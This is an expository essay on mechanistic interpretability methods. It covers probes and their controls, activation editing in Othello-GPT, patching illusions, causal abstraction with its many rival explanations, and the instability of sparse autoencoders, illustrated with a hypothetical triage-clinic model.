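Barez and colleagues describe 2016 to 2019 as the years when probing flourished and produced a large catalogue of what activations contain, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "chest" might always belong to category 7. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. If a probe scored 97 percent on parts of speech and 92 percent on random labels, memorisation could account for most of its success.

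Pimentel and colleagues disagreed with the many researchers who had concluded that simple probes are always better than complex ones. They argued that the probe that predicts best gives the closest estimate of the information, however complex the probe is. They preferred to compare activations with a simpler source of the same information. On one grammatical task, BERT, an early Google language model, provided at most 12 percent more information than such a source. *Conditional probing* (2021) built this kind of comparison into the method by measuring what an activation adds beyond a baseline.

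Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, distinguishes two uses of probes. One is to find where in a model a property is easy to extract. The other is to serve as a guess at how the model's later layers might read the activation, and a probe used this way shouldn't be able to do anything that those layers plausibly can't.

None of these controls tests whether the model uses what the probe finds. In 2020 Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, a method of erasing a property from the activations and letting the model continue with what is left. They trained a linear probe to detect the property, then removed from every activation the direction the probe used. A new probe might still find the property along another direction, so they repeated this until linear probes failed. To check that the damage came from losing the property, they also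 tested the effect of removing the same number of random directions. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions worsened when that property was removed.

Harding identifies two weaknesses in this method. A non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property after erasure, so a model whose answers don't change may be using it in a form that the linear probes missed. Erasing one property can also damage another. Suppose the direction (1, 0) carries urgency and (1, 1) carries how frightened the writer sounds. The activation (2.5, 4) then has a fear reading of 6.5. Removing urgency leaves (0, 4) and lowers the fear reading to 4, so a change in the model's answer could come from the lost urgency or the reduced fear.

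### Harding's criteria as experiments

Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. Harding turns each criterion into an experiment with probes.

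For information, a probe has to predict the property well on inputs it hasn't seen.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher edits an activation so that every plausible probe for that property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give almost the same readings as before. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in the expected way. In an example Harding takes from a referee, a model gives "is" a 99 percent probability and "are" 1 percent as the next word after "the man with the children". If the model relies on the information that the subject is singular, erasing that information should bring both words close to 50 percent. If the model instead gives "was" 99 percent and "were" 1 percent, the edit has changed the output, but the model still treats the subject as singular.

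To test for misrepresentation, a researcher needs an example that the model gets wrong. Harding imagines that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while trying to change nothing else. If that misrepresentation caused the error, BERT should now assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

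This experiment would distinguish two kinds of failure at the clinic. Suppose the model answers "No" to a stoical patient who is having a heart attack. If the probes read "routine", and changing that reading to "urgent" changes the answer to "Yes", the model had misrepresented his condition. If the probes already read "urgent", as they mostly did for the missed hazards in the study by Basu and colleagues, the model represented his condition correctly but failed to use the information.

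No experiment can fully meet these standards, because nobody can train a probe for every other property that an edit might disturb. Harding treats them as an ideal that real experiments approximate to varying degrees, and calls the criteria building blocks for a theory. Yetman, in *Representation in large language models* (2025), objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general. Yetman also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets conditions for attributing beliefs, also finds that criterion redundant for its purposes. Testing for misrepresentation is worthwhile even if the criterion is unnecessary, because an edit that repairs a model's mistake is evidence that the model uses the edited information.

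### An internal board in Othello-GPT

Othello is a good test case because its rules determine what an edit should do. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

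In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, the model Coelho Mollo and Millière use as an example, on lists of Othello moves. Each token named the square of one move, and the model learned to continue a partial game with a legal move. It never received a picture of the board or the rules. The researchers then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), linear probes did poorly, but non-linear ones had an error rate of only 1.7 percent. The activations therefore carried information about the board, though apparently in a complicated form.

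To test whether the model used the board state that the probe read, Li and colleagues edited the model's activations. If the probe read a black disc on some square, they could adjust the activation in small steps until it read a white one, then let the remaining layers finish the computation. Changing a disc's colour makes some moves legal and others illegal, so they knew which predictions to expect. They reported that such edits could control the model's behaviour in certain situations. This is better evidence of use than a drop in accuracy, because crude damage can easily make a model predict bad moves but is unlikely to make it predict the moves that would be legal on one particular altered board.

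*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the code was simpler than it had seemed. The activations encode each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Suppose the reading along some direction is +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. A black disc then reads +1 before Black's moves and −1 before White's, and a white disc does the opposite. Both colours average zero over a game, so a linear probe for "black" finds almost nothing, while a linear probe for "mine" works well. Using the "mine" and "yours" labels, Nanda and colleagues could control the model's predictions by simple vector arithmetic. The earlier linear probes had failed because experimenters trained them to detect a disc's colour instead of whose disc it was, so a probe's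 failure is weak evidence that the information is absent.

A researcher can test whether a model uses its internal representation of the board by changing a correct representation into an incorrect one and checking whether the model's predicted moves change. To test the misrepresentation criterion, a researcher would look for a position where the model predicts an illegal move and the probe decodes an incorrect board, then check whether correcting the representation also corrects the move.

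*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the finding to larger models. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned very similar features of the board, and that matching these features to the board without labelled examples was up to 99 percent accurate. This strengthens the case that models trained on Othello come to contain information about the board, but it doesn't test whether they use that information.

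### Good predictions of orbits, wrong laws of gravity

When several descriptions of the world can be read from the same activations, an ordinary probe can't show which of them the model uses. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and proposes a test based on how a model learns. A few examples never determine what to predict for new cases, so any learner has to favour some patterns over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. If a model has learned the laws of planetary motion, it should favour patterns that fit those laws when it learns a new task about planets.

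Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², which relates the force between two bodies to their masses and the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that could predict orbits, as Kepler could, had also learned Newton's law.

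A transformer with 109 million parameters trained on 10 million sequences of planet positions, about 20 billion tokens in all. The sequences came from simulated solar systems with one to ten planets, with positions recorded at regular intervals. The model's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

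The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose outputs depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In Newton's theory, these quantities determine the next position. The model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states. The researchers also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

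A larger version of the force experiment used 10,000 simulated solar systems and a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different formula in each of five samples of the model's predictions, and none was Newton's. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program recovered the right law every time from the predictions of a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was feasible.

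*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this failure to how the experiment presented positions to the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens started with random vectors, so the model had to learn which bins were close together. A linear probe for position on the trained vectors reached an R² of only about 0.86, and a model that doesn't represent distances accurately will have difficulty learning a law about them.

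Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, and added noise to the inputs so that the models would learn to tolerate small errors. When the models received the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the forces with an R² of about 0.9. When the models received only the last two positions, R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the forces. Two successive positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. The models with the longer input made better predictions, so accuracy did not indicate that a model had learned about forces.

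This counters the claim that an ordinary transformer can't learn to encode forces, but the only evidence comes from linear probes. The new simulations were also easier in one respect, because the strength of the star's pull was the same in every system and the force depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' main experiment, the masses varied. To show that a model uses the force, a researcher would have to change the encoded force and check that the predicted path bends by the right amount.

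Vafa and colleagues ran a similar learning test on Othello. They trained a transformer on the game until its top prediction was a legal move more than 99 percent of the time. They then assigned 0 or 1 at random to each board position, fine-tuned the model on 100 examples, and checked whether it made the same prediction for different move sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the model scored 0.70. An untrained transformer scored 0.71, so learning the game had not helped. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to predict the board itself, it often predicted a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. The model seems to have recovered only as much of the board as it needed to work out the next move.

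Learning the game did help with other tasks. When trained to judge which colour had more discs on the board, the transformer that had already learned the game was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from scratch. These mixed results are compatible with the editing experiments because Harding's criterion defines use relative to a task. A model can use an internal board to predict legal moves but not rely on it when it learns a new task from 100 examples. A researcher at the clinic who finds that the model uses urgency to answer "Yes" or "No" can't assume that it also uses urgency when writing advice to the patient.

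### When an edit misleads

An edit can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use what the researcher thinks she has edited. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model uses the feature as a causal lever. But the feature never reaches that value in ordinary operation, and later layers may treat normal values differently.

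Harding raises the same worry about edits in general. An edited activation may be unlike any the model produces by itself, and its effects can grow stranger with each later layer. The opposite error is also possible, because a backup mechanism may compensate for the edit and make something the model uses look unimportant.

Editing is still useful despite these worries, but it needs better comparisons. The clinic's researcher can use small edits and check that random edits of the same size have less effect. She can also look at how the next layer's prediction changes, before a backup mechanism has had much chance to act. Or she can avoid artificial values by replacing the activation for one message with the activation for another that differs only in urgency. The model produces both activations itself, but Harding notes that this method assumes the model represents the second message correctly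 and represents no other difference between the two messages.

Researchers call this kind of replacement activation patching. An activation carries many properties, so they often replace only the part along one direction, which is a form of subspace patching. In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that this can make it seem that a model normally uses that direction when it doesn't. The replacement can change the answer by activating a dormant pathway, a part of the network that could affect the answer but normally doesn't.

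Suppose again that an activation has two numbers. The first is 2 for urgent messages and 0 for routine ones, but no later layer uses it. Raising the second would push the answer towards "Yes", but it is 0 for every message the model normally receives. Urgent messages therefore have the activation (2, 0) and routine ones (0, 0). A researcher then patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The part of (2, 0) along this direction is (1, 1), and (0, 0) has no such part, so patching the routine message with the urgent one gives it the activation (1, 1). This raises its second number from 0 to 1 and moves the answer towards "Yes". A probe along the same diagonal would also separate the two kinds of message perfectly. The researcher would have a good probe and a successful edit for a direction that plays no part in how the model normally answers.

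She can expose the illusion by patching the two numbers separately. Replacing the first doesn't affect the answer because no later layer uses it, and replacing the second changes nothing because it is 0 in both messages. The answer changes only when she patches a direction that combines the two. Some methods search for the direction that changes the answer most, and they can find a combination like this one. Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in real language models as well as in a mathematical example.

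Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it would also cover some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the cases in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. If Wu and colleagues are right, failing the separate test doesn't prove that a direction is irrelevant. The researcher would then need to look at how the later layers respond to the values the direction takes on ordinary messages.

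## Can one computation be given several incompatible interpretations?

Suppose the researcher's edits to the clinic's model all have the effects she predicted, and she concludes that the model checks for a tight chest and a heavy arm and then combines the two. A colleague might explain the same results with a different algorithm. Philosophers faced an extreme form of this problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

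Hilary Putnam proposed in 1967 that an object runs a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that the object goes through the program's steps. By 1988 he thought such maps were far too easy to find. For example, a program might alternate between two states, A and B. A rock lying in the sun is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states at four successive moments can be called r1, r2, r3 and r4. If "A" means r1 or r3, and "B" means r2 or r4, the rock has run A, B, A, B. In 1992 John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules would match the program's structure. Philosophers call these triviality arguments because, if they succeed, almost any object trivially runs almost any program.

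Chalmers replied in the 1990s that such a map covers only what the object actually did, while a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. If someone had pressed a different key, WordStar would have shown a different letter, but nothing in the wall corresponds to pressing a key and getting the right letter. Chalmers also required the object to divide into parts that match the parts of the computation, with the same causal relations between them (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*).

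Interpretability researchers have turned Chalmers's requirement into a test, because they can rerun a neural network from a changed state as often as they like.

### Swapping states between two runs

Geiger and colleagues propose that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it. This means that there is a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, and that a change to the network has the same effect as the corresponding change to the algorithm. In symbols:

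τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

L is the network and H is the algorithm. The map τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm.

For a small example, suppose a network receives three facts about a patient, each 1 if true and 0 if false: a tight chest (C), a heavy arm (A) and fainting (F). It answers "Yes" if the patient has fainted or has both of the other symptoms. The researcher thinks it uses one intermediate variable, M:

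M = C and A

answer = M or F

She also thinks a particular neuron holds M. To test this, she uses activation patching, copying the neuron's value from a run on one patient (the source) into a run on another (the base). Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention when they use an algorithm to predict its result. If the base patient has only a tight chest and the source patient has a tight chest and a heavy arm, M is 1 for the source, so the network's answer for the base patient should change from "No" to "Yes".

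Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. With three yes-or-no facts there are eight possible patients, which make 64 pairs of a base and a source. If the neuron holds M, the network gives the predicted answer in all 64 cases and the IIA is 1.

Now suppose that the neuron holds only C, and a later layer combines it with A. The researcher takes a base patient with only a heavy arm and a source patient with only a tight chest. M is 0 for the source, so she expects "No". But the swap changes only C, so the network combines the source patient's tight chest with the base patient's heavy arm and answers "Yes". Her prediction is wrong in 8 of the 64 cases, so her mistaken hypothesis has an IIA of 87.5 percent. A wrong interpretation can therefore score highly if it leads to the same predictions as the right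 one for most swaps.

In real networks, single neurons seldom match the variables of an algorithm, so researchers often apply an alignment map, which converts the activation into a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers and convert the result back into an ordinary activation. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that is given two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no set of neurons that held the result for one pair, but the algorithm fitted after they rotated the space of activations.

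### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A perfect IIA would be more informative if only one algorithm could achieve it. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations.

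Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways. First, they ran each circuit (a subset of the neurons and connections) by itself and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. Second, they started with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold their intermediate variables. They found 159 placements with a perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

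A circuit can have many readings partly because a neuron can have more than two levels of activity. In a second XOR network, one circuit had 24 readings. Its first neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when only one is 1, and least active when both are 1. If a researcher sets the threshold between "low" and "high" activity at −0.003, the neuron computes "not both", but if she sets it at 0.321, it computes "neither". Either choice can lead to a complete and consistent account of how the circuit computes XOR.

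As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The number of explanations fell as networks learned more logic gates at once, up to about four. Language models learn many tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations for them, but they are also vastly larger.

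These counts overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they give the same algorithm and only place it in different neurons. Some of the algorithms are also closely related. Four of the 56 formulas that the researchers tried on the second network passed the test, including "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". By the ordinary rules of logic, these two are the same formula written differently, and they use the same neurons. But thousands of explanations would remain for the first network even if we discarded nine in ten.

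A researcher can examine a small group of neurons completely, though nobody can list every circuit in a language model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose groups of 12 neurons in three models with between one and two billion parameters and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The models answered questions that needed two steps. To reach the answer "Scar", for example, a model had to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba and then answer a question about Simba. When Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had while the model answered the first step alone, the model usually preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

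In one model, 4 of the 12 neurons were enough to change the answer to the *Lion King* question. Across the three models, the full group changed the model's preference in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two non-overlapping subsets of the group could each change it alone. A researcher who found only one subset could easily have reported it as the place where the model computes the first step. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results.

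### A map that does the work itself

These results all used fairly simple alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. Every swap gives the answer that the algorithm predicts, regardless of how the network actually works.

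In the small triage network, for example, suppose each of the eight possible patients produces a different activation in some layer. A sufficiently complicated map can contain a list of these activations, look up which patient an activation came from, work out M for that patient, and present M as one of the new numbers. When the researcher swaps in a different M, the map works out what the answer should now be and converts the numbers back into an activation that makes the later layers give that answer. Because the map is computing the algorithm itself, the algorithm fits perfectly.

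This is a more sophisticated version of Putnam's trick with the rock, since the map again relies on a list of states. Unlike the rock, however, the network passes a counterfactual test, because the map gives the correct result for every swap. Requiring correct counterfactuals therefore does not rule out trivial interpretations unless we also limit which maps are allowed.

The proof assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer can still produce every answer, and that the network has enough neurons for the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close to meeting these conditions. A perfect map might still be impossible to find in practice, so they trained maps of increasing complexity and measured their IIA on new examples.

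One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had a single intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. The researchers tested it on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies at many stages of training. With a complicated map, the algorithm fitted perfectly even in models whose weights were still random. Such a model can't do the task, so most of the ability that the IIA seemed to reveal must have come from the map. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so this experiment is evidence that the problem is wider than the researchers proved. In a separate test with pairs of objects, a complicated map achieved an IIA above 80 percent on a small untrained network.

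Barez and colleagues' survey lists the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems. The results for untrained networks show that this problem matters in practice. An auditor who saw only the perfect score might conclude that the model had a sensible procedure for choosing the name, when it had none.

### Restricting the map

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a complicated map achieved nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance, so it could be used to distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

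There is also reason to expect linear maps to find what a network uses, because if a linear map can extract some information, a later part of the network can probably extract it easily too, as Geiger and colleagues point out. They knew of no causal variable that a pre-trained large language model stores in a non-linear form, but most researchers have searched with linear tools, which would miss such a variable. Small networks that learned to repeat sequences do store information non-linearly, using a vector's direction for a symbol and its length for the symbol's position in the sequence.

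A researcher who insists on linear maps is therefore assuming something about how the network stores information, which the swaps do not test. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but admit that they can't justify this formally. They also found that even a linear map sometimes achieved a higher IIA than the network's accuracy, which suggests that the map itself had learned part of the task.

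Restricting the map is necessary to stop every algorithm from fitting every network, but several algorithms may still fit the same network. Nearly all the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted for the first XOR network came from reading one neuron at a time with one cut-off, which is about as simple as a map can be.

### Preferring the simpler explanation

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this can solve the problem, and ask whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. In their experiments, simplicity did not identify a single best explanation. For example, in one of the 24 readings of a circuit, the first neuron computes "not both" and the second computes "neither". Another reading swaps these two roles and the inputs to one other gate, but is otherwise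 identical. Any measure of simplicity that counts neurons or gates therefore gives both readings the same score.

Simplicity is also hard to weigh against fit. If a simple map has an IIA of 90 percent and a complicated one has an IIA of 100 percent, researchers have no agreed way to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra complexity. Earlier researchers had the same difficulty deciding how complex a probe should be.

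A preference for simple algorithms is also useful even when the simpler one fits slightly worse, because we can only talk about a model's errors if we accept an interpretation that doesn't fit perfectly. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that compares objects correctly except that it treats one unlike pair as the same. An algorithm with this exception built in fits the network perfectly, so under that description the network never makes a mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to use the simpler algorithm. This is the disjunction problem again, in which a direction that responds to press-ups is interpreted as meaning "an emergency or sore muscles".

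Two considerations could justify accepting the worse fit. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may better predict what a system will do next. Or the larger system may treat the exception as an error and gradually correct it. If nurses report the clinic model's false alarms and engineers use the reports to retrain it, the model is moving towards the simple algorithm, which is a reason to describe departures from it as mistakes.

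*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats the choice between interpretations as part of a broader question about what makes an explanation good. It defines a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability, sets out explanatory virtues, which are qualities that give a reason to choose one valid explanation over another, and compares the field's methods by them. This is better than relying on a single score, because it would count against an explanation that fits as well as its rival but is worse in every other respect. It helps less when one explanation is simpler and the other more accurate, because someone still has to decide how much each virtue matters, which depends on what the explanation is for. It also doesn't help with the mirror-image readings, which have the same virtues to the same degree.

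### Predicting new cases

A map that works by looking up activations should fail on inputs that aren't in its list. Sutter and colleagues tested this with the sentences about giving and found that IIA was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. When the names were familiar, the complicated maps had worked even on new sentences and in untrained models. The test inputs therefore need to differ from the training inputs in a relevant way. At the clinic, a researcher might train the map on messages about hearts and test it on messages about strokes.

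This requirement can rule out an interpretation that is just a list, but it can't decide between two that make the same predictions. XOR has only four possible inputs, and many explanations agree on all four. Researchers can always give a language model new inputs, but two interpretations may keep agreeing as long as the researchers test them in the same way.

Yavuz gives an example from a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had to choose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 percent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had similar effects on reworded questions and reduced the preference by 24 percent on ten new ones. Someone who thought the neurons held the country's capital would have predicted all of these results.

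Yavuz then gave the neurons the values they had taken for other countries. If they held the capital, this should have changed the answer, but it made almost no difference. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question was. They seem to supply a steady signal that the model needs to answer, and there is no sign that they carry information about Paris or any other city. More questions of the same kind would never have exposed the mistake, but the swap did because the two interpretations predict different results for it.

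### When the choice affects a decision

Physicists can describe a swinging pendulum with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's. The two theories use different basic quantities but predict the same motion, and an engineer can use either. Méloux and colleagues give this pair as an example of scientists accepting rival theories, and suggest that people who want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation of it. For people who want to understand the network, however, they consider having thousands of conflicting explanations a failure.

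Sometimes rival explanations describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a program to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for the simple task of continuing a sequence of tokens by copying what had followed them earlier. Circuits found with common tokens had different connections from those found with rare ones, so it looked as though the models treated the two differently. But even repeated searches with the same kind of token found different circuits. The connections found with one kind of token also helped with other kinds, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99 percent of their performance.

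To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the circuits for those rules. A developer who had read the original circuits as separate mechanisms might have tried to repair the model's handling of rare tokens separately. The tests found no evidence of a separate mechanism to repair, at least at the level of connections between components. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes a related approach to whole networks, but compares their representations because the number of possible circuits grows very rapidly with the number of layers.

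Other rival interpretations fit the same past evidence but can lead people to act differently. Suppose a neuron in the clinic's model is active whenever a patient reports both a tight chest and a heavy arm. One researcher interprets it as "signs of a heart attack" and another as "complaints about two parts of the body". Both interpretations fit every message and every swap the researchers have tried. The nurse can still ignore the disagreement when she reads the message about the heavy arm, because she should phone this patient first under either interpretation.

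The auditor has to decide whether the clinic can rely on the model during flu season, when hundreds of patients will write about sore throats and aching legs. If the neuron responds to signs of a heart attack, it will stay inactive on these messages. If it responds to complaints about two parts of the body, the model may mark many of them as urgent, making the real emergencies harder to find. She can settle this by running some flu messages through the model and checking whether the neuron activates, without having to find the one true interpretation of the network.

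The location of an algorithm can matter to the developer, though a nurse would have no reason to care about it. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce the model's response to alarming words, a developer who wants to weaken that response may change one group and find that the other still produces it. Two explanations that differ only in where they place the same algorithm would then lead him to different repairs.

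The same comparison works for any decision. The person responsible can ask what she would do under each interpretation, and she needs to choose between them only if the actions differ. To choose, she needs an input or a swap for which the interpretations predict different results. If she can't find one before she has to act, she can look for an action acceptable under both. In the flu season, for example, the clinic could keep the model but have a nurse read every message that mentions the chest, regardless of the model's output.

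## Is it enough to know which concepts are active?

The single neuron has two competing labels, "signs of a heart attack" and "complaints about two parts of the body". Researchers can now produce labels for millions of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If the clinic attached a sparse autoencoder to its model, the auditor could get a list of active concepts for every message, but she would still have to work out what the model represents as true about the patient.

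### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first half of the network, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes one coefficient for each feature in the dictionary. No coefficient can be negative, and most are zero. The second half, the decoder, stores a direction of length 1 for each feature. It multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds the results to a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

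Here f₁ is the coefficient of the first feature and d₁ is its direction. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and b to lower the average of this loss over a large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active feature, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Another design, TopK, keeps only the k largest coefficients instead of using this penalty.

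Suppose an activation is (3, 4), b is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network could rebuild the activation exactly from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third alone. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the solution with one feature.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Chalmers describes one with 34 million features that researchers built for Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 100 of the features are active at a time, and just under half of all the features seemed interpretable.

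### From top texts to a label

Features have no labels after training. To label one, researchers run a large collection of texts through the model, pick out those that activate the feature most, and look for what those texts have in common. Because there are millions of features, a language model has to do most of the labelling. In the Claude study, Claude itself labelled the features. Chalmers finds this somewhat questionable because it makes the model's own judgement the standard for what a text is about.

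The texts at the top of the list can also be unrepresentative of the rest. The Golden Gate Bridge feature got its label because texts and pictures of that bridge activated it most strongly, but other bridges can activate it too. Suppose a researcher tests it on 100 texts about the Golden Gate Bridge and 100 about other bridges, and it is active for 95 of the first group and 20 of the second. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is then too narrow to cover those 20 texts, while "bridges" is too broad because the feature is inactive for the other 80. We can't tell from the activation counts alone whether those 20 texts are errors or part of a wider meaning, which is the disjunction problem again.

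Some features may not stand for concepts. One feature in Claude, labeled "sycophancy", is active when the model flatters the user. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may correspond to a trait of the model rather than something it represents.

### Dictionaries that change when the seed changes

Barez and colleagues list splitting, absorption and instability among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders. Splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones. A feature for chest pain might become separate features for chest pain at rest, after exercise and after a meal. So the number of concepts the auditor finds depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

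Absorption is more dangerous for the auditor. It happens because the loss penalizes the sum of the features' coefficients. Suppose the direction (1, 0) means "urgent" and (0, 1) means "stroke". All messages about strokes are urgent, so their activation is (1, 1). Representing it with both features takes coefficients that add up to 2, while a single feature along the diagonal needs a coefficient of only about 1.41. The loss is therefore lower if strokes get their own feature that already includes the urgency, and the "urgent" feature then stays at zero for every message about a stroke. An auditor who searched the log for active "urgent" features would miss some of the most serious cases, even if the label fitted every text that did activate the feature.

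The dictionary also depends on chance, because training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the seed. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features appeared under different seeds. They saw the same problem in three models and several autoencoder designs. TopK autoencoders were more sensitive to the seed than ones trained with the L1 penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but shouldn't count as a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

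The 30 percent figure may make the problem look worse than it is, because features differ greatly in importance. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare details of wording or spelling.

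Even the unstable features reflected some real structure. One autoencoder might describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might describe the same plane with (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). In artificial data where the researchers knew the true features, autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered such shared subspaces but divided them up differently. An auditor could therefore train several autoencoders and put more trust in the features that recur. This wouldn't protect her against absorption, though, because the loss function rewards absorption under every seed.

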